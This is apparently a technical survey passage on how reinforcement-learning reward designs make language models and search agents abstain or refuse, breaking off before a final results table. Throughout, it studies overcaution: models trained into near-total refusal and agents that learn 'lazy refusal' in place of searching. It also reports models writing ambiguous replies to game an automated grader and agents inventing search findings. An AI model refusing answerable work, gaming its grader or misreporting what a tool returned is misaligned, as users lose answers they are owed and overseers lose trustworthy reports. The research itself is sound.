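Suppose a group has six wrong answers, which score −1 each, and two abstentions, which score 0. The average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. An abstention is 0.75 above the average, so its advantage is 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If the developer penalizes abstaining by 0.9 points, the average falls to −0.975 and an abstention is only 0.075 above it. But the standard deviation also shrinks to a tenth of what it was, so the advantage is still +1.73.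 For any group of w wrong answers and u abstentions, the advantage of abstaining is √(w/u) as long as abstaining scores even slightly higher than being wrong, so a mild penalty has no effect in these groups.

It does have an effect in groups that contain a correct answer:

| Payment for abstaining | Advantage of abstaining: 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | Same group, without dividing by the standard deviation | Advantage of abstaining: 2 correct, 4 wrong, 2 abstentions |
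|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | +0.75 | +0.30 |
| −0.5 | +1.73 | +0.38 | −0.15 |
| −0.9 | +1.73 | +0.08 | −0.50 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO. Under this method, the size of the penalty matters in every group, as the column without the division shows.

Normalisation thus weakens a penalty for abstaining but does not cancel it. Suppose every group has two abstentions and six attempts, and each attempt has the same chance of being right. A penalty of 0.9 should make answering worthwhile when that chance is above 5%. But averaged over the possible outcomes of the six attempts, the advantage of abstaining stays positive until the chance reaches about 23%. A penalty of 0.5 should set the threshold at 25% but in effect sets it at about 33%. With no penalty, the threshold remains 50%. An agent trained this way can end up more cautious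 than the written reward implies, though still bolder than it would be without the penalty.

Experiments with different penalties for abstaining loosely fit this picture. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on medical questions with four options, where a blind guess is right a quarter of the time and most groups should contain a correct answer. The model abstained on 78% of questions when the reward for abstaining was 0, on 7% when the penalty was 0.25 and on none when it was 0.5. On competition maths without options, after a supervised stage that taught the model to abstain, it still left 81.2% of problems unanswered with a penalty of 0.25, 44.4% with a penalty of 0.5 and 5.4% with a penalty of 0.95.

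The maths result is weaker evidence of excess caution than it seems. When the penalty for abstaining was 0.95, the model answered nearly every problem and got only about a quarter right. At a penalty of 0.25, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 37.5%, so many of the problems the model declined at that level weren't worth answering. A model that skipped the supervised stage solved 66% of the problems under the 0.25 penalty, so that stage seems to have made the model worse at maths as well as teaching it to abstain. Jha and colleagues also used small test sets of about 100 questions.

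Training settings can change the outcome even when the reward stays the same. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, three-way training with batches of 64 questions quickly led to 100% abstention, while batches of 128 and 256 caused milder drops in accuracy. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar sensitivity in a reproduction of KnowRL. KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds. Every run that used the learning rate in the published code, or skipped an initial supervised stage, collapsed into refusals. A run with the supervised stage and a different learning rate ended with refusals at 0.2%. The model in that run probably answered too often, since its average reward, which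 also counted format and factual reasoning, settled at −0.637, while a refusal earned +1 for correctness.

Question difficulty also helps explain why TruthRL did better on CRAG than on Natural Questions. Before training, 53% of Llama's attempted answers on CRAG with web pages were right, and after three-way training it declined 24% of the questions. On Natural Questions, 41% of its attempts were right before training, and it declined 54% of the questions afterward. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the corresponding figures on Natural Questions were 34% and 83%. A rational agent would also abstain more on harder questions, so this pattern alone doesn't show that training went wrong, but it fits the theory of Che and colleagues, in which collapse happens only if attempts lose points on average.

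### KARL's reward and its two stages

KARL uses each group of eight sampled responses to judge whether the model can answer a question. If at least one response is correct, a correct answer earns 1 point, and wrong answers and abstentions both lose 1. If no response is correct, an abstention earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1. The judgement changes as the model learns, whereas earlier methods labelled questions once, before training. When Wei and colleagues tried such fixed labels in a variant of TruthRL, the score on CRAG (correct minus wrong) fell from 37.2 to 32.7.

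In the group with two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, KARL's reward changes the advantage of abstaining from +0.30 to −0.58. In the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, the advantage stays at +1.73, because normalisation rescales the 2-point gap in reward to the same value as before. Once GRPO has normalised the rewards, KARL's rule is almost identical to a fixed penalty of 0.99 for every abstention.

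In theory, a flat penalty of 0.99 would put the answering threshold at 0.5% and lead the model to guess at nearly everything. Yet when Gao and colleagues used KARL's reward alone throughout training, Llama still abstained on 50.0% of Natural Questions, with 36.0% correct and 14.0% wrong. This is close to the result of the three-way reward. The groups without a correct answer can account for the difference from theory, since training on them favours abstention however small the gap in reward. This effect grows as the model abstains more, because each group then contains fewer attempts and more groups lack a correct answer.

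Gao and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Because wrong answers and abstentions earn the same, a group that contains only those two has no influence on training, and the model can improve its recall without being pushed to abstain. The other half use KARL's reward, so that the model keeps abstaining on some questions. The second stage begins halfway through training and uses KARL's reward for every question, which teaches the model to abstain where it still fails.

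Both stages were necessary. Lengthening the first stage from none of training to all of it raised Llama's accuracy from 36.0% to 50.6% and lowered abstention from 50.0% to 18.0%, but with no second stage the model got 31.4% of questions wrong. When the first stage used only the plain reward, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage did not reverse this because there were no abstentions to reinforce. However, using the plain reward for 75% of first-stage questions led to more abstention than using it for 50%, which suggests that some of these differences are noise.

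KARL's test for whether a question is within the model's reach is crude. If the model has a 10% chance of answering correctly, a group of eight attempts will include at least one correct answer 57% of the time, and KARL will then penalize abstention on a question that the model usually gets wrong. Smaller groups are more likely to cause the opposite mistake, where a question within reach is treated as out of reach. If the model has a 20% chance of answering correctly, a group of four attempts will include no correct answer 41% of the time, compared with 17% for a group of eight. With groups of four, the model trained with KARL answered only 32.2% of questions correctly and abstained on 56.8%. *REIN* (2026), which describes a later method with the same test, therefore treats the boundary as an estimate that depends on the group size, the current model and the sampling settings.

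KARL also needs training questions that the model can fail. When Gao and colleagues used KARL to train a model on questions it originally got right about 90% of the time, the trained model abstained on 0.5% of test questions and got 51.0% wrong. Training on questions it originally got right about 10% of the time worked nearly as well as training on the standard mix.

Choosing questions by difficulty is thus another way to influence caution. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training that gave 0.5 points for abstaining, which sets the threshold at 50%. The developers sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and discarded questions whose responses all earned the same reward. They sorted the rest into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each, so that hard questions could not dominate. In the low-reward bands, they required at least one abstention among each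 question's responses.

### Excess caution or lost guesses

*KARL* makes its main comparison on the Natural Questions test set, using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next word. "Right-or-wrong" is the plain reward, given only for correct answers.

| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Precision | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 41% | −16.6 |
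| Llama, right-or-wrong | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 56% | 12.6 |
| Llama, three-way | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 75% | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 72% | 26.0 |
| Qwen, untrained | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | 34% | −21.5 |
| Qwen, right-or-wrong | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | 37% | −26.0 |
| Qwen, three-way | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 70% | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 52% | 2.1 |

With Llama, the three-way reward produced 21.4 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than the right-or-wrong reward. KARL recovered 7.8 of them by answering 13 more questions, so about 60% of its extra answers were right. At a threshold of 50%, those questions were worth answering, and declining them was excess caution. The other 13.6 correct answers would have come with 27 wrong ones, a success rate of about a third, so the model was right to decline those questions. On this estimate, a little over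 a third of the lost accuracy came from excess caution, and the rest came from giving up guesses that were more likely to be wrong than right.

Three-way training left Qwen answering only 17% of questions and cut its accuracy to about half of what it had been before training, which looks like a more extreme case of excess caution. But KARL's extra answers were right only 43% of the time (14.4 correct and 19.1 wrong), so under the three-way stakes it scored lower than the training it was meant to improve. Someone who considers a wrong answer only half as bad as a correct one is good would still prefer KARL, because answering would then be worthwhile above a 33% chance of being right. The 43% average could also hide questions that Qwen knew well but declined anyway.

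Gao and colleagues rank the methods differently because they use a reliability score that penalizes abstention more heavily. The score is (1 − U)(1 − F) + U × T, where T, U and F are the shares of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. A model that declines every question scores 0, the same as a model that answers every question wrong. With Qwen, KARL scores 51.3 on this measure, compared with 26.0 for the three-way reward.

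Clearer signs of excess caution appear on questions unlike those used in training. On biomedical questions from BioASQ, KARL's Llama answered 24.2 more questions per 100 than the three-way version, and about 77% of the extra answers were right. That share was 74% on TriviaQA, a set of easier general-knowledge questions, and 90% on multiple-choice school science questions. For Qwen, the three shares ranged from 55% to 61%. Caution learned on hard questions seems to have carried over to easier ones, where it was less appropriate.

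These calculations assume that KARL mainly changed which questions the model answered. It may also have improved the model's answers, as Zhang and colleagues found for TruthRL, in which case some of the gain would come from better recall rather than less caution. Forcing the three-way model to answer the questions it declined would separate the two effects.

Caution and ignorance can also look similar in a single reply. One question was what type of database *Library Literature and Information Science* is. The three-way model replied that the database indexes articles on library science but that it didn't know the specific type, and the graders counted this as an abstention. KARL's model gave much the same description, called it "often a bibliographic or index database" and was marked correct. Gao and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I don't know" before judging correctness, because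 models had learned to write ambiguous replies when a language model alone decided whether they had abstained.

### TIAR's variable payment

Like KARL, Pan and colleagues start from the sampled group, but they calculate p, the share of attempts that were correct, excluding abstentions, rather than checking for a single correct answer. By abstaining, a model avoids an expected loss of 1 − p and gives up an expected gain of p, so they set the value of abstaining at 1 − 2p. This is +1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed.

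Answering is worth 2p − 1 on average, so a fixed reward of 0 for abstaining already separates easy questions from hard ones at p = 50%, although they present it as treating all questions as equally difficult. Making abstention worth 1 − 2p instead keeps the threshold at 50% and doubles the difference in value between answering and abstaining everywhere else.

Adding this bonus for abstaining directly to the reward has the side effect of raising the group's average. In the group with two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, p is one third, so abstaining earns 0.33. The higher average lowers the advantage of a correct answer from 1.51 to 1.35. Training therefore reinforces correct answers less on hard questions, where they are rare and most useful. When Pan and colleagues tried this version, average accuracy fell to 66.31%, from 67.07% with the three-way reward. Their main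 measure of abstention, an F1 score that combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declines with the share of its abstentions that are warranted, rose only from 72.45 to 72.60.

TIAR avoids the side effect by first calculating the advantages from the ordinary three-way reward. It then adds 1 − 2p, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the advantage of abstentions only. With a weight of 1, the correct answers in the example keep their advantage of 1.51, and the advantage of the abstentions rises from 0.30 to 0.63. If five of six attempts are correct, the advantage of abstaining falls from −0.71 to −1.37, which discourages needless caution on easy questions. But in the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, it rises from 1.73 to 2.73, so TIAR strengthens the push towards abstention in the groups that Gao and colleagues say caused the early surge.

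Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B for 20 steps on 656 CRAG questions. They tested the models on AbstentionBench, which includes questions with no known answer, missing details or false premises. With Llama, TIAR had a higher F1 score than the three-way reward on 17 of 31 test sets and higher accuracy on 11 of 24. TIAR's average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for the three-way reward. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would still win on at least 17 of 31 test sets by chance more than a third of the time.

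The paper's abstract reports that TIAR had the best F1 scores in five of six categories, but the detailed results, which use one test set per category, show it first or tied for first in two categories with Llama and three with Qwen. Each result comes from a single training run, and the judge that graded the answers had agreed with human annotators only 82.3% of the time. Setting the weight to 0.3 gave worse results than setting it to 0 or 0.5, which Pan and colleagues attribute to unstable training. TIAR did not collapse at its recommended weight of 1, but accuracy barely changed, so there is little sign that it led the model to answer more of the questions it could get right.

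## Charging a model for refusing questions it could answer

KARL and TIAR estimate during training which questions a model can answer. A simpler method is to label each training question as answerable or unanswerable beforehand, then deduct points when the model refuses an answerable one. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained models this way with three different penalties, so its results directly show the effect of penalising these refusals. An unanswerable question here is one that nobody could answer from the information given, such as a maths problem that asks for x² + y but gives no information about y.

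### How ordinary training erodes refusals

Developers add unanswerable questions because reinforcement learning without them tends to make a model answer everything. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, all of which had solutions. A correct answer earned 1 point, while a wrong answer or a refusal earned nothing. On word problems with missing information, one model refused 30% before this training and 8% after it. The other three refused 1% or fewer afterwards. The habit of answering can spread to unanswerable problems because, as Bottman and Oblomkov explain, an update on one class of question also changes the model's behaviour on another.

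Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, where a model earned the point only by refusing. Three of the models now refused 79–85% of the word problems with missing information. The fourth refused only 4%, and did not learn to refuse until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less, but one model's accuracy dropped from about 55% to 45% when half the training problems were unanswerable.

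One of the models also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, although its extra training covered only maths. This is only weak evidence that it can tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones, because the researchers didn't test it on answerable factual questions, and a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%.

The erosion also depends on how it is measured. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B similar training, after a supervised stage, using only solvable problems. When the prompt invited the model to say "I don't know", it refused 73% of unanswerable word problems before the training and 74% after it. But a separate score for handling missing information, which gives more credit for asking about the gap than for refusing, fell from 33.5 to 8.8 out of 100. The model could still refuse when invited, but it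 had largely stopped pointing out missing information on its own. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also links this stage of training to a loss of abstention.

### Abstain-R1's reward

Liang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate 4,600 worked examples from several subjects, including refusals that explained what was missing. They then used GRPO on the maths problems that Shi and colleagues had built, with about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable. Besides a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

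| Type of question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | – | 0 | +0.3, or +1 if the model also says what is missing |

A small language model checked the explanations against reference explanations. In a sample of 174, it rejected 94 that a stronger model accepted, so many good refusals probably received a reward of 0.3 instead of 1.

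This reward doesn't penalize wrong answers, so if the model were told that a question was answerable, it should always guess, however small its chance of being right. Refusing can be the better choice only because the model doesn't see the labels and must estimate whether a question has an answer.

### Three penalties compared

The researchers repeated the training with the penalty for refusing answerable questions set to 0, 0.5 and 1. They tested the models on about 2,900 questions from eight subjects:

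| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused and said what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Supervised stage only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Penalty 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Penalty 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Penalty 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

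Without a penalty for refusing answerable questions, reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate of such refusals, from 17.3% to 36.2%. The rewards for refusing unanswerable questions can explain this, since the model lost nothing by refusing whenever it was unsure. A penalty of 1 brought the rate down to 20.4%. The penalty therefore reduced caution, as the threshold formula predicts, and the remaining false refusals are not evidence that it made the model more cautious. In the last row, where refusals earned no reward, the model answered almost everything, including 95.6% of the unanswerable questions.

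Most of the caution removed by penalizing the model for refusing answerable questions was excessive. With a penalty of 1, the model answered 15.8 more of every 100 answerable questions than it did with no penalty, and got 11.1 more right. If the gain came from answering more questions and not from better answers, about 70% of the extra answers were correct.

However, the model also answered 14.3 more of every 100 unanswerable questions. If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the penalty was worthwhile only where more than about 69% of questions are answerable. Most everyday use probably meets that condition, but the threshold is almost exactly the share of answerable questions in the training data, 70%. The model trained without a penalty could be better for someone who expects many unanswerable questions.

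The results also varied by subject. In maths, the only subject in the reinforcement learning stage, refusals of answerable questions fell from 4.5% before any training to 0.4%, and accuracy rose from 46.6% to 71.2%. Such refusals rose from 21.5% to 39.0% on general-knowledge questions, and also rose in medicine, ethics and reading comprehension. The model seems to have carried over the habit of refusing to other subjects more than the habit of answering solvable questions, although the supervised stage, which covered all these subjects, may have contributed to the extra refusals.

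Not all of those refusals were mistakes. Liang and colleagues count a refusal as false whenever the question is answerable, even if the model would have got it wrong. On general knowledge, the trained model gave 17.5 fewer answers per 100 questions than the original, but only 5.5 fewer correct ones. About 31% of the withheld answers would therefore have been right, so at a threshold of 50% most were not worth giving.

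### Why doubling the penalty did little

Raising the penalty for refusing from 0 to 0.5 increased accuracy on answerable questions by 11 percentage points, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 added only 0.1. The second increase lowered refusals by another 2.4 percentage points, but almost all of the extra answers were wrong.

Part of the explanation lies in the incentive itself. Suppose the model thinks that a question has probability q of being answerable and that it would then answer correctly with probability p. Answering earns qp on average. Refusing earns s(1 − q) − cq, where s is the average reward for refusing an unanswerable question and c is the penalty for refusing an answerable one. Refusing pays better when

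q < s/(p + s + c).

With p at 0.5 and s at 1, the model should refuse when q is below 67% if there is no penalty, below 50% if the penalty is 0.5, and below 40% if it is 1. Each 0.5 increase in the penalty lowers the cut-off by less than the one before.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation strengthens this effect. Liang and colleagues sampled five responses per question. The table gives the advantage of a refusal in two such groups for an answerable question, if every response earns the formatting point:

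| Penalty | 3 wrong answers, 2 refusals | 1 correct answer, 2 wrong, 2 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | −1.22 | −0.91 |
| 1 | −1.22 | −1.07 |

In the group without a correct answer, any penalty discourages refusing, and its size makes no difference. Even a tiny penalty therefore trains the model to guess on questions it never gets right. Gao and colleagues found the reverse for the three-way reward, where groups without a correct answer always favour abstaining. This account assumes standard GRPO, which matches Liang and colleagues' description of their method, although they list a different way to calculate advantages in their settings.

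Neither mechanism explains why the model with the larger penalty also refused more of the unanswerable questions, 68.1% against 63.9%. A larger penalty may help a model learn to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. Random variation between training runs could also explain the difference, since there is only one reported result for each penalty.

### Changing the payment on other models

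Jha and colleagues didn't label questions as answerable. They kept the three-way reward's values for right and wrong answers and varied a single payment for every "I don't know". On their multiple-choice medical questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model responded very differently from the 2-billion-parameter Granite model:

| Payment for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct | Granite 2B: abstained | Granite 2B: wrong | Qwen 4B: correct | Qwen 4B: abstained | Qwen 4B: wrong |
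|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 48.0% | 41.0% | 10.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78.0% | 6.0% | 55.7% | 16.0% | 27.0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 46.4% | 60.0% | 6.5% | 33.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 50.8% | 60.6% | 0% | 39.3% |

A rational agent might behave much as Granite did when its abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78%, so the jump isn't necessarily a sign of instability. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of these questions right when it had to answer. An agent with that accuracy that couldn't tell easy questions from hard ones should answer everything at a threshold of 37.5% and nothing at 50%. Qwen started at 67.5%, so answering still made sense at higher thresholds. A reward for abstaining that suits one model can therefore make another abstain on every question. Jha and colleagues describe rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 as moderate, yet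 Granite declined every question at 0.3.

Qwen's results show little excess caution. When the reward for abstaining dropped from 0.3 to 0, the model answered 24.4 more questions per 100, but only 32% of the extra answers were right. Declining those questions had therefore been sensible under either reward. These percentages are rough because the test sets were small.

Rewarding or penalizing abstention has little effect on a model that almost never abstains during training. When Jha and colleagues gave Granite the option of answering "I don't know" to maths problems, it did so 0.03% of the time before training. Reinforcement learning then had almost no abstentions to reward or penalize, and with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the trained model never abstained. After a supervised stage taught the model to abstain, a reward of 0 led it to abstain 96.1% of the time.

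### When the labels are wrong

Penalizing refusals only on answerable questions requires accurate labels. "Answerable" can mean that a question has an answer or that a particular model can find it, and Abstain-R1's labels show only whether an answer exists.

Suppose a training set contains 20 obscure history questions labelled answerable, and the model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. Under Abstain-R1's reward, an attempt earns 0.1 on average and a refusal loses 1, so the model learns to guess. It gets 2 right and 18 wrong, which under the three-way reward would score 16 points lower than refusing all 20. Suppose the set also contains 20 geometry problems that the model solves 90% of the time, but the developer has mislabelled them as unanswerable. Any answer earns 0, while a refusal earns at least 0.3, so the model learns to refuse. It gives up 18 correct answers and avoids 2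 wrong ones, which under the three-way reward would again score 16 points lower, this time compared with answering all 20.

Raising the penalty would push the model harder to guess at the history questions. It would not help with the geometry problems, because the penalty never applies to questions labelled unanswerable. Labelling mistakes do less harm when they are scattered. If only 1 in 10 of the geometry problems had the wrong label and the model couldn't tell which, answering would earn 0.81 on average, while refusing would lose at least 0.8.

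Real labels contain such errors. Shi and colleagues used a language model to make problems unanswerable, and two of them reviewed a sample of the rewrites and found only 86.9% correct. Liang and colleagues trained on the resulting dataset. Tong and colleagues screened their own problems with an automatic filter that agreed with human experts 93% of the time.

Jha and colleagues tested much worse labels by replacing a random 30% of the answers in a supervised stage with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, Granite abstained on 21% of medical questions, compared with 7% without that stage. About half of the answers lost to the extra abstention would have been right, well above the 37.5% threshold, so this was excess caution. Lowering the reward to −0.5 reduced abstention to 3%, but accuracy stayed at 39%, compared with 49.1% for the model that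 skipped the supervised stage.

Labels can also go out of date. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) asked models about copper horse armor in Minecraft. Wiki pages from before April 2025 don't cover it, but later pages give its protection as 4 points. So whether a model should refuse the question depends on the date of its sources.

A model's ability also changes during training, but supervised methods such as R-Tuning take their labels from the untrained model. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that such training cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.1% to 28.6%. In a separate experiment, they briefly trained a model on questions it already answered well, and its chance of answering correctly rose on 69% of the questions it had been less than 50% likely to get right. Not all of these questions became worth answering,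 but labels based on the untrained model would have missed any that did.

KARL's running estimate avoids this problem. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also bases the reward for refusing on the model's estimated ability, and lowers that reward when a search agent refuses more often than the estimate justifies.

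## Search agents that refuse instead of searching

A search agent answers a question by sending queries to a search tool, reading the results and searching again if necessary. Its chance of being right depends on both the search results and what it learned in training. Developers usually reward only a correct final answer, so the agent gets no reward for reporting that a search failed.

Search agents trained only to answer correctly rarely abstain when they can't find the answer. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) took 557 questions and hid every passage in a Wikipedia index that contained the answer. Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained this way, never abstained and got 94–97% of the questions wrong. Even when the search tool returned a message that it had found nothing reliable, Search-R1 abstained less than 1% of the time and often described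 findings that the tool had never returned. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained on at most 2.3% of the questions when the tool worked normally, although they answered many correctly from memory.

Searching can undo a correct refusal. In *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models 889 questions that had no proper answer, for instance because one step relied on a false premise. Giving a model a search tool reversed 20–67% of its correct refusals, while only 4–17% of its other responses became correct refusals.

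In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Fengji Zhang, Tianyu Fan and colleagues tried to correct this by rewarding the agent for refusing. A fixed reward sometimes made the agent refuse every question, so they developed abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL), which adjusts the reward to the agent's estimated ability on each question.

### Why refusing is easier to learn

The AWA-RL team write that agents are biased towards "lazy refusal" because a search takes many steps and a refusal takes one. Their reward doesn't penalise searching, so the advantage of refusing is that it is easier to learn.

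If an answer requires four correct steps (a good query, the right passage, a good follow-up query and a correct reading of the result), an agent that gets each step right half the time will answer correctly about 6% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 point and refusing earns 0.1, the agent scores better by refusing than by trying. With practice, it might get each step right 90% of the time and answer correctly 66% of the time, but an agent that has learned to refuse gets no practice. The same refusal works for every question, whereas each search needs its own queries.

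### Fixed payments for refusing

The AWA-RL team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. One question was what happened to the Curonians, a Baltic people who lived in the area where the German mechanic Erich Zakowski was born. The agent could take up to 20 turns with the search tool. In some runs, the team applied GRPO directly to the model, which they call training from scratch. In others, they first trained it to imitate 5,000 successful searches by GPT-oss-120b, a larger open model.

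A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer 0, so a fixed payment for refusing was also the answering threshold. These are the average results on three benchmarks, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue:

| Payment for refusing | From scratch: correct | From scratch: refused | Prepared: correct | Prepared: refused | Prepared: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
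| 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 0% | 99.9% | – | – | – |
| 0.2 | 0% | 92.1% | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| 0.4 | – | – | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| 0.6 | – | – | 43.8% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| 0.8 | – | – | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |

The agent refused 99.9% of the questions when it was trained from scratch with a reward of only 0.05 for refusing. At that reward, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 5%, and the same model trained without a reward for refusing got about half the questions right. This is therefore a clear case of excess caution that the size of the reward can't explain. GRPO's reward normalisation probably contributed, since it favours refusing in any group without a correct answer, however small the reward for refusing. The agent also failed to learn how to search. With a reward of 0.2 for refusing, it still answered about 8% of the questions and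 got essentially all of them wrong.

Preparing the agent beforehand prevented the collapse, presumably because it could already earn points by answering. As the reward for refusing rose, the agent gave fewer correct answers, but a larger share of its answers were correct. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.2 made it withhold 22.7 more answers per 100 questions, and 6.4 of those (28%) would have been right. An agent that knew its chances would have withheld only answers with less than a 20% chance of being right, so this agent was slightly too cautious.

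When refusing earned a reward of 0.8, the prepared agent answered too often. Its answers were right 74.7% of the time, so an average answer earned less than a refusal. One possible reason it didn't refuse more often is that training also rewarded it for citing the documents needed to support the correct answer, which may have encouraged it to keep searching.

A fixed reward for abstaining doesn't always cause collapse in an agent trained without preparation. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, trained a 3-billion-parameter search agent from scratch with a reward of 0.5 for every "I don't know". It refused 53.1% of the questions and got 30.6% right, compared with 45.1% for an agent that was trained only on correctness and answered everything. They call this extreme over-conservatism. Yet only about 27% of the withheld answers would have been right, which is below the 50% threshold,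 so most refusals made sense under this reward. Their set-up differed from the AWA-RL team's in several ways, including partial credit for nearly correct answers and a limit of three searches, and any of these could have prevented a collapse.

BAPO, the method Liu and colleagues propose, resembles KARL in rewarding a refusal only when no sampled attempt is correct. Two other rules withhold this reward, one early in training unless the refusal rate falls below 5%, and the other when the attempts give many different answers. A 3-billion-parameter agent trained with BAPO refused 16.8% of the questions and got 44.8% right. Without these two rules, it refused 35.2% and got 37.8% right.

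About a quarter of BAPO's refusals were on questions that the agent trained only on correctness could answer. But Liu and colleagues counted a question as answerable if that agent got it right in any of five tries. One success could be luck on a question the agent usually gets wrong, so many of those refusals may have been sensible.

### Unanswerable questions in the training data

The AWA-RL team also tried mixing unanswerable questions into the training data instead of rewarding every refusal. All the test questions had answers. When 10% of the training questions were unanswerable, the agent trained from scratch refused 6.0% of the test questions and got 48.3% right. When 30% were unanswerable, it refused 52.2% and got 30.5% right.

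If the agent can't tell which questions are unanswerable, the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions itself rewards refusing, as it did for Abstain-R1. Suppose that refusing an unanswerable question earns 1 point and that such questions make up a share u of the data. Answering is then worthwhile when the chance of getting an answerable question right is above u/(1 − u), which is 11% when u is 10%, 25% when it is 20% and 43% when it is 30%. Moving from 20% to 30% removed 22.9 answers per 100 test questions, and about 52% of them would have been right, which is above the 43% threshold. Part of the loss may reflect weaker search skills instead of caution, however.

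Even with 30% unanswerable questions, the prepared agent refused only 1.8% of the test questions. It had imitated only successful searches, so it probably produced few refusals for training to reinforce. That can't be the whole explanation, because a fixed reward of 0.2 raised its refusal rate to 24%.

Imitation alone worked better than the team suggests by calling it a failure. When 10% of the examples in the supervised stage were refusals, the agent declined 10.9% of the test questions and lost only 0.5 correct answers per 100. Nearly all of those refusals avoided an error. But when the share of refusals was raised to 20% and 30%, the agent declined 13.1% and 10.7% of the questions, so a developer could not control the agent's caution by changing that share.

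### How the courage factor sets the payment

AWA-RL begins by running a version of the agent that doesn't abstain on every training question and recording its success rate, p. It raises any p below 0.05 to 0.05, so that even a hopeless-looking question retains some incentive to search. The base payment for refusing is then

1 − p^g,

where g is the "courage factor", a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Because p is a fraction, a smaller g makes p^g larger and the payment for refusing smaller.

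If a question has p = 0.3, an attempt earns 0.3 points on average. When g is 1, refusing earns 0.7, so the agent should refuse. Lowering g to 0.2 raises p^g to about 0.79 and reduces the reward for refusing to about 0.21, so the agent should answer.

Attempting and refusing have the same expected reward when p = 1 − p^g. This break-even success rate is 0.5 when g is 1 and about 0.25 when g is 0.2. The AWA-RL paper compares the reward for refusing with p^g instead of p, which would put the break-even rate at only 0.03 when g is 0.2. But the average reward for an attempt is p, so the reward favours refusing on many more questions than the paper's comparison implies.

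The reward for refusing also depends on how often the agent refuses. The expected refusal rate for a batch of questions is 1 minus the average of p^g, with a minimum of 5%. The reward falls if the agent refuses more often than expected, reaching −1 when it refuses everything, and rises if it refuses less often, reaching 1 when it never refuses. The team smooths the refusal rate over training steps and changes the reward in increments, so that one unusual batch has little effect.

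Suppose every question in a batch has p = 0.3 and g is 0.2, so the expected refusal rate is 21%. Before smoothing, the reward for each refusal is about −0.07 if the agent refuses 40% of the time, but about 0.63 if it refuses only 10% of the time, more than double the reward for an attempt. Refusing remains the better choice until the agent refuses about 19% of the time, even though the base reward favours answering every question.

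The correction therefore works like a quota for refusals. It prevents collapse, but it can also encourage the agent to refuse questions worth answering. In a mixed batch, refusing a harder question earns a higher base reward, so a well-trained agent should fill most of the quota with harder questions.

### Caution that remains after shaping

The results for different courage factors, averaged over the same three benchmarks, are:

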